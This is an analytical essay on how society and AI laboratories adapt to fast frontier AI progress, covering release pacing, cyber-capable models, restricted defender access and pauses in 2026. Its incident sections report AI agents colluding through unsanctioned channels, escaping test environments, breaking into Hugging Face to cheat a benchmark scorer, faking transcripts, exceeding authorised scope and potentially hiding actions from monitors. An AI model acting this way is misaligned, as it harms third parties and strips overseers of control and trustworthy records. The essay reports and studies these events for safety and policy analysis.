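*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. The paper describes harm as developing in five stages: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Society can adapt at each of the last three stages. If terrorists wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, the threat of prosecution might deter them, repaired software might make the attack fail, and backup generators might keep hospitals running if it succeeded.

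To adapt, people have to identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it works. Bernardi and colleagues warn that carrying out a response can be very slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely known.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society can cope with shocks from advanced AI. This might show which countries are better prepared, but judging whether any of them will be ready in time also requires an estimate of when those shocks will arrive.

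In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher who used to sit on OpenAI's board, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". The first laboratory to reach a dangerous capability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later the same capability can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

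Suppose defenders can clearly foresee a capability at time F, and attackers can easily get it at time W. A defence that takes D months to put in place will be ready only if:

D < W − F

Toner would lengthen the buffer at both ends, by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and by delaying their spread for a limited time.

The formula doesn't include the date of the next frontier release. If a stronger model came out tomorrow, defenders would still have as long as before to prepare for the current one's abilities, unless the release helped attackers get those abilities sooner. Frequent releases cause trouble mainly by increasing the number of defences people have to work on at once. If a new danger appears every R months and each takes D months to defend against, that number is about D/R. If each defence takes eighteen months and a release every two months always brings a new danger, people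 will be working on nine defences at once. If only one release in four brings a new danger, they will be working on just over two.

Toner didn't think the buffer would always be long enough. She was pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats, economic disruption and the risk of losing control of AI all came within a few years. She also limited her argument to misuse. People have often adapted to the misuse of new tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter than themselves.

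### OpenAI's releases and the law

OpenAI released eight numbered models in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Month | OpenAI's release | Law |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | |
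| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 (limited preview) | |
| August 2026 | | EU enforcement of those duties begins |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | |
| January 2027 | | RAISE Act takes effect |

The median gap between releases was two months, and the average was slightly shorter. Some of these models were modest updates, though, and counting only GPT-5 and GPT-6 leaves a single gap of thirteen months.

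In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated that model, as a precaution, as the company's first with "High" cyber capability. Astra became the first to reach "Critical" in September. Those seven months may be the most relevant interval for people who defend software. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

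Laws take much longer. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two years later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers, in June 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI released all eight models between those two dates.

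However, a law can apply to new models without being rewritten. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would cover next year's models too. Most of the long delay therefore happens only once, and later adaptation may be faster. Rules that depend on examining a particular model are harder to apply when new models come out this quickly. Illinois requires audits, but an audit that took three months would often finish after the model's successor came out.

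Legislators can also give themselves more time. The EU's first duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At its usual rate, OpenAI would make another eight releases in those sixteen months.

### Adoption is a different thing

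The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey data cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026). That is an increase of about one percentage point between one OpenAI release and the next.

A firm can adopt AI without adapting to it. If a company starts using AI to write code and nobody checks the code for security flaws, the survey counts it as an adopter even though it may now be easier to attack. A water company that has never used AI might be well adapted to AI-assisted hacking because it has updated its software and can run its pumps by hand. The Census figures are better evidence of how quickly AI might change jobs and businesses than of how well anyone could withstand its misuse.

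### Giving defenders a head start

Software security is the best available test of Toner's idea, because AI developers have given defenders a capability before everyone else, and there are some counts of the vulnerabilities those defenders fixed.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it shared the model with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

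By June, Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best cyber tools, whereas it had reached about 200 organisations.

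OpenAI restricted some of Astra's functions but not the whole model. On 3 September it released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At launch, users could have it check code for security flaws but not create programs that exploit them, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported. A small group of testers had the full cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

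Some defenders have made a lot of repairs since April, and others very few.

| Who made the repairs | How they found the flaws | Repairs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, in one version of Firefox | testing Claude Mythos Preview | 271 |
| Companies fixing their own code | Claude Opus 4.7 | over 2,100 in three weeks |
| Microsoft | AI and other methods | over 1,400 in October's update |
| Maintainers of open-source projects | Anthropic's scans | 217 by 2 November |

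The first two figures come from an Anthropic update in May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Microsoft's figure is in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), which reports that September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly load. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI bug hunting.

Open-source projects make their code public and often rely on volunteers. Anthropic said in May that their maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. By then it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Many of the others were still within the usual 90 days before public disclosure, so Anthropic expected more patches soon.

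Repairs came slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared Anthropic's public record of its open-source scans on 8 September and 2 November. In those eight weeks, the record gained 11,813 findings but only 15 repairs. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws. Even if all 217 repairs were to those flaws, fixing the rest at 15 every eight weeks would take about nine years.

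The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the record only occasionally and can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. VulnCheck, a security company, has traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work. Many of the findings may also need no repair. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and were still assessing the other nine. But sorting real flaws from false alarms also takes maintainers' time, so more findings can still slow repairs.

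Anthropic's larger figures do not show how many flaws Glasswing partners fixed. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but that figure counts only discoveries.

The shortage of people also makes Anthropic's initial spending look too heavily weighted towards credits. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits could pay for writing patches, but a volunteer with a long queue of reports might have benefited more from money to hire someone.

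A patch protects users only after they install it, and Hackaday points out that administrators have to test and deploy Microsoft's enormous updates. New models can also find flaws that earlier ones missed. After Mozilla fixed everything one model had found in Firefox, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 serious flaws, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla has fixed many of them, in some cases with patches the model proposed. A well-staffed organisation evidently can, and must, keep repairing its software from one model to the next.

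### Did restricted access buy much time?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) rejected the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers could already do much of what Anthropic was holding back, and defenders had less of a head start in finding flaws than it seemed.

The evidence of an advance is better for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Anthropic gave its models 250 attempts to turn known flaws in a part of Firefox into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 twice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) adds that the test removed some of Firefox's defences and that nobody has independently repeated it. Still, a difference that large suggests that the restriction withheld something attackers would have wanted.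 Finding flaws and exploiting them may therefore have different buffers, which is easy to miss when both are called "cyber capability".

Restricting access can also hold back defenders. Some security researchers complain that the limits on one of OpenAI's programmes for them disadvantage them against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A head start is most useful to organisations that can get into the programme and have staff to act on what they find, and volunteers and small companies may lack both access and staff.

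Restricted access has probably helped the largest software companies. But the busiest maintainers need more people to fix flaws more than they need help finding them, so a model that finds even more would give them little extra protection unless it also did much of the checking and patching. The 2,100 repairs with Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos, also show that defenders can do a lot without the strongest model.

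### Does slow diffusion leave enough time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will have more time to adapt than the pace of releases suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy gradually because organisations are slow to adopt even capable AI. Narayanan defended this view against Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, in the 2025 conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

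Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many jobs inside real organisations, and that these organisations are careful where mistakes have serious consequences. A tool that books flights or spends money has to be much more reliable than one that writes research reports, which can be useful even with some errors. He expected AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever happened inside AI companies.

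He also thought that releasing weaker models helps society build something like an immune system. If weak models spread first, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve. If governments try to prevent all spread and fail, people might face a very strong model without having practised on weaker ones. This is one of the better arguments for incremental deployment, though it leaves open how soon the stronger models should follow.

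Cotra replied that average adoption is the wrong measure, because the first disaster could come from whoever adopts AI fastest, including criminals, who won't wait for a regulator's approval. Only replacing every job with AI would have to wait for the most cautious employers.

She is right about attackers, and her point counts against the slow-diffusion view in another way. Defence often depends on the slowest organisations, such as a hospital with old software. If AI spreads slowly, these organisations will be slow to protect themselves with it, and attackers who move quickly could gain an advantage. Slow diffusion could therefore make misuse of AI more dangerous, even though it gives workers time to adjust.

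So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI helped to uncover. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 it traced to Anthropic. Hackaday reported that, by late October, 26 of the more than 4,000 flaws Microsoft disclosed in 2026 had appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. These low rates give some support to Narayanan's 2025 claim that cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place", but they don't rule out undetected attacks or attacks through flaws that defenders haven't found.

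Cotra's larger worry was that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own AI research and put minimal effort into products. The public would see little change for a few years and then face a very capable system all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected AI to need real-world experience. But he said he would substantially change his views if AI companies were rapidly letting their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

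OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company, according to Axios. This is a step toward what Narayanan described but well short of it, and Astra was also released to the public, so people have not gone without intermediate systems. To settle the disagreement, outsiders would need regular information on how AI companies use their own models. Cotra and Narayanan both wanted rules that would make it available.

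They disagreed more about what to do if the warning came late. Cotra asked what should happen if a trial in 2025 found that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would rather screen orders for the necessary materials than pause AI, but he accepted that some form of pause might be justified if the evidence were strong enough and attackers couldn't turn to open models instead. So even someone who expects AI to diffuse slowly can support holding capabilities back when a defence will take longer than the time available.

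### What governments did in 2026

In 2026, the US government suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export control directive, according to a notice from Anthropic. Governments can act much faster with powers they already have than by passing a law. But suspending access doesn't repair software, and it can interrupt repairs if defenders lose access too. The suspension also didn't stop Anthropic's releases for long, since the company was selling Fable 5.2 by November.

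After AI agents broke into other companies' systems over the summer, the main American response was a voluntary accord. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it in late September, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord gives the government no legal means of enforcing the companies' promises, though they may well keep them.

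In September it emerged that the Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to answer questions, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the best-known incident, its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so it wasn't a reaction to that attack. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't require either country's companies to do anything.

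Other governments did little more about frontier models. Britain's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on them. The EU could now enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and New York's law was about to take effect, but legislators had passed both before the incidents.

Governments can't fairly be expected to produce a new law within three months, since New York's took more than eighteen just to go from a vote to taking effect. But they could have done simpler things in three months, such as paying open-source maintainers or helping hospitals install updates. The US government has helped in a smaller way. According to CNA, it now works with Anthropic to vet the organisations that receive the least restricted cyber access, a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

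## What if the harm comes before release?

A model can do harm before release, while its developer is training it, testing it or using it for the company's own work. The argument for incremental deployment mostly assumes that the danger begins at release. On that assumption, developers can release weak systems while mistakes do little damage, and keep any system that looks too dangerous inside the company, where it can't hurt anyone. But if a model is dangerous before release, withholding it keeps it away from criminals without making it safe, because the risky act is building it.

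*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, made this argument eighteen months before it became news. It warned that agents working inside a company could sabotage its research, copy their own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them. Some of this could happen during training, so tests just before release would come too late. Developing models in secret also exposes the public to a risk that nobody outside the company knows about or agreed to.

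Suppose building and testing a model carries a 1% risk of a serious accident, and releasing it adds another 3%. Cancelling the release would remove three quarters of the total risk. If building and testing a stronger model carries a 6% risk and releasing it still adds 3%, cancelling would remove only a third, and the developer would already have taken the larger risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the decision to release matters less when a larger share of the risk comes before release.

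The risk of harm before release doesn't make it safer to build in private. A laboratory that skips releases runs the same risks in training and testing, and outsiders know less about them. Safe Superintelligence's original plan therefore seems worse, because the company would be working with a system near superintelligence before the public had tried any of its earlier ones. OpenAI's preference for gradual release over secrecy still holds, but the case for building the next system is weaker, since a developer can't learn from releasing that system until it has built it without catastrophe.

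Lessons from one release can still make the next training run safer, but only if they arrive before the run starts. A developer that trains its next model while the public is still trying the last one takes on the new risk without those lessons.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was running the models with reduced safeguards. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems, though none of this was part of their task.

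Since this model was never on sale, no decision about release could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's technical report explains that the company runs such tests to make its models safer. Testers can't find out how dangerous a model is without giving it some opportunity to do dangerous things, and in this case a safety measure led to the harm. An argument for replacing public release with longer private testing should account for that risk.

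The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI safety organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake, so the record of the agents' actions was partly unreliable.

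Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for material that would help them pass the test, called ExploitGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The investigators later refined this account, concluding that the agents mainly aimed to understand how the test's scoring program worked. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it.

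Apparently, the agents' goal was not to hurt Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI. This is only mildly reassuring, since 700 agents attacked a real company over a score. Pachocki points out that they obeyed one limit, not to manipulate people, but ignored others they should have inferred from the values OpenAI had taught them. Their alignment training seems to have covered some situations but not the one they were in.

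### Two months of warning

OpenAI could have anticipated the Hugging Face breach. Its technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and agents causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

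This is a problem for the argument that small steps give developers time to correct their mistakes. The agents' behaviour worsened gradually over about two months, as Boaz Barak expects failures to do, but the warning did not help. A gradual warning helps only if somebody is watching for it and has the authority to stop the work. OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents and its main frontier training runs, but not every training run or test in which a model could use tools.

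The outside investigators can't settle how badly OpenAI handled the events of May. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues list a longer period on Redwood's website, starting on 26 June, but it also excludes May. The best evidence about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though it had little to gain by inventing them.

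A defender of incremental development can still cite the episode as support. The agents did limited damage, people found out, and OpenAI changed how it trains and tests its models. On this view, developers are learning from the failures of weak systems, as OpenAI promised in 2023, though the failures now happen in the laboratory. This is a fair argument for taking small steps in training rather than large ones, but it depends on the next failure also being small. Cotra, giving her personal opinion on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

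At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Two companies with different models and training methods had the same kind of accident within months of each other, so OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

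### What the laboratories stopped, and what they have restarted

OpenAI already had a rule for dangers that begin before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. If the model reaches "Critical", the framework also requires them during development, whatever the company plans to do with the model. OpenAI rated no model Critical until Astra, so the development rule apparently did not apply to the research model behind the July break-in. The threshold for requiring safeguards during development was too high.

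After the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed several kinds of work. By the start of December 2026, OpenAI had restarted its training, but Anthropic's latest delays were still in force.

| Company | What stopped | Dates | At the start of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks, announced 18 August | resumed |
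| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | until 28 August | resumed |
| OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | resumed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | release planned for October | cancelled; successor released 17 November |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next frontier model | November to January, at least six weeks | still delayed |
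| Anthropic | general release of new frontier models | announced 30 November | still paused |

During the August pause, OpenAI put its largest training run on hold but continued smaller runs and evaluations to look for evidence of alignment before going further, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The break-in was not its only reason for caution. On 7 August, it had announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which played no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model down specifically over cyber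 concerns.

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environment. They found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no route out that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

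The September incident suggests that the August repairs were not enough. It also shows some improvement. In July, hundreds of agents attacked another company over several days, while in September OpenAI caught a single model with limited access. But two incidents are too few to show a trend, and the agents in July had a test that gave them a reason to keep trying.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came from a different kind of test. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. For example, an agent with this fault might be asked to tidy one folder and go on to reorganise the company's server. Cancelling the release protected customers, who would have encountered the fault at once. But OpenAI's own staff would encounter it too if they used the model internally, where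 it might have access to much more valuable systems. A decision not to release a model with this kind of fault therefore has to come with limits on internal use.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported at the end of August that the company had also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its November delay affects pretraining, an earlier stage in which a new model learns from a huge body of text. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, chief executive Dario Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported that Anthropic had also moved more than 100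 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### Checks at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. During research, the company relies mainly on containment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, frontier models now train without a connection to the live internet, and a control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. OpenAI also wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that gathering it will slow its releases.

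Stopping a model quickly is probably easier than detecting a problem and deciding to stop. OpenAI's August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaced something suspicious. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm or pause the work. It could therefore take an hour for anyone to give the order that takes effect in 35 seconds. That would have been fast enough to interrupt July's multi-day attack, but it might be too slow for a model that can do damage in minutes, and the hour begins only after monitoring detects something. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

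Internal deployment may be the weakest of the three stages. To be useful to OpenAI's employees, a model needs access to the company's code, its Slack messages and more of the internet, so OpenAI can no longer keep it sealed off. IT之家 reports that the company then relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. But the model's reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors, and Pachocki says nobody has solved alignment well enough. OpenAI also can't learn from public use of the model at this stage, because it hasn't been released yet.

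A review before training is also difficult because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's answer in August was to train and test a smaller model first. That is sensible, but it assumes the smaller model will behave like the larger one, and the same assumption causes trouble when developers learn from public releases. A training review is more likely to be reliable on matters that don't depend on the new model's intentions, such as whether it can reach the internet or whether staff can shut it down.

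Outsiders have started to examine some of this work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that METR would assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Apollo Research would investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. These assessments could provide the independent evidence that was missing for May, if the assessors get the access they need and can publish their findings.

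### Continue, but more slowly

After the summer's incidents, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic argued for continuing to build stronger models, but only as fast as safety work allows.

Pachocki's reasons for slowing down are mostly technical. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them and become harder to interpret as models improve. AI companies currently train models to behave well by rewarding good conduct or by building on good examples in the training text. He thinks rewards can fail in situations the training did not cover, and that good conduct learned from text can fail under pressure, because a model trained hard on difficult goals may learn to distort well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. He suspects this happened in recent incidents with another company's model.

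Because of these problems, he warns that no laboratory can responsibly scale at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, and that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies will eventually enforce those standards. He makes permission to continue depend on evidence that he thinks the field does not yet have enough of, so his position is not a general case for building the next model.

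In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from the belief that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it. He thinks a careful company can improve the industry by showing that safer practices are possible, so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. A company at the front has more of this influence, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading laboratory, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, but he does not estimate how much the strategy has sped up the field.

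He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. He does not say what evidence would change his mind.

His proposals for American law would move the main checks ahead of release. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or deploying it internally, and outside testers could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work.

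The length of the wait matters a great deal if AI takes over most of the research. If each new model had to complete the wait before helping to create the next one, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. So Anthropic's rule would give people some time to study each model but would do little to stop a rapid series of them. The legal version would substantially limit how often AI could improve itself, but not how much it improved each time.

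In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that developers needed to pace frontier development. On 30 November, he and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. They argued that even an aligned system might escape human control if it became too capable for anyone to understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

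They would measure a model's progress partly by its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts the next piece of a text. For the first threshold, they would require developers to show that they can reliably monitor the model. Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, some of which Pachocki acknowledges. InfoCom reports that laboratories can't easily compare their results, that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore let a model become much more capable without crossing a threshold. Other evaluations might catch this, and OpenAI wants to use some.

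Pachocki, Amodei and Altman all run or help run companies that profit from continued development. Even so, all three now want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before building a stronger model, not only before releasing it.

### Building stronger AI for defence

Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is still defence against other AI. He expects some agents to pursue their own aims and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. A criminal might also give an agent a harmful task, and the agent might go well beyond what he intended. Other dangers might come from technologies that AI helps to create, such as engineered pathogens.

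Harm before release does not directly defeat the argument, because a laboratory could build stronger AI to defend against these threats without releasing it to the public. But the laboratory would first have to contain the model, which for a while may be among the most dangerous attackers in the world. If containment fails, the laboratory will have created the threat it wanted to guard against. In July, Hugging Face had to defend itself against the agents of a company that was trying to make AI safer.

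The defence argument also doesn't justify going faster than defence requires. Suppose the most dangerous outside models are nine months behind the best ones. A defender that has the best models might get more protection from running many more copies of them or repairing software than from training the next generation. A new generation becomes necessary if rivals are about to catch up or if the current models can't do the job at all. If the leading developers slowed down together, they would face fewer new threats from each other, and any remaining need for speed would come from developers outside the agreement.

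Pachocki accepts part of this. He warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness" and calls racing ahead at all costs absurd. But he doesn't say how much stronger a defensive model has to be than its attackers, so no one, including OpenAI, can use his argument to work out when to stop.

### Are the warnings self-serving, and the pauses too small?

Some critics suspect that Amodei is asking for rules that will protect Anthropic from competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from the verdict of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also thought that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would let established laboratories write the rules and keep everyone else out.

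His objection could defeat the proposal even if the danger is real, but only if the rules would shut out companies that pose little danger, or if officials are more likely to misuse their power than laboratories are to cause a disaster without oversight. Amodei's outline applies to frontier models, so it might never cover a video start-up. It would cover a small company that wanted to reach the frontier, and the cost of audits could deter that company from trying. That is a reason to write the rules carefully and perhaps to pay for some of the audits with public money.

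There are reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors evidently didn't see losing six weeks as a disaster. But a share price can rise on any one day for many reasons, and a company can profit from a true warning. Nobody seriously disputes that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which published its own account.

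Other critics take the danger seriously and think the response has been too weak. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI itself has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

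thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of outside assessors but argued that their access falls short of the "employee-level access" Altman had pledged in September. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside the company for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, however, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are much better than a company's word alone, and weaker than what an air accident investigator would expect.

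These critics are right only if the problems are too deep to fix in the time the laboratories allowed. The September incident, coming so soon after August's repairs, is some evidence that they are. Isolating a training computer might take only 11 days of hard work, but no one has suggested that 11 days is enough to solve alignment. The length of a pause also matters less than who decides when it ends. OpenAI judged for itself that it was ready to resume in October, and Anthropic will make its own decision in January.

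### Does slowing down concede too much?

The opposite complaint is that restraint by the leading laboratories will let someone else take the lead. President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

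Zuckerberg's view is reasonable if each company can recognise a dangerous model in time and has enough reason to hold it back. Meta's delay is an example. But OpenAI missed its warning signs for weeks, and Hugging Face suffered most of the immediate harm. A company that doesn't bear all the harm from its accidents will usually take too many risks, even if it isn't reckless.

Google's conduct gives some support to the worry about competition. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September essay, but Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reported that a Google manager had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it argues that this is a reason for common standards. If rivals don't slow down, a careful company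 that keeps pausing will lose influence over how the strongest AI gets built.

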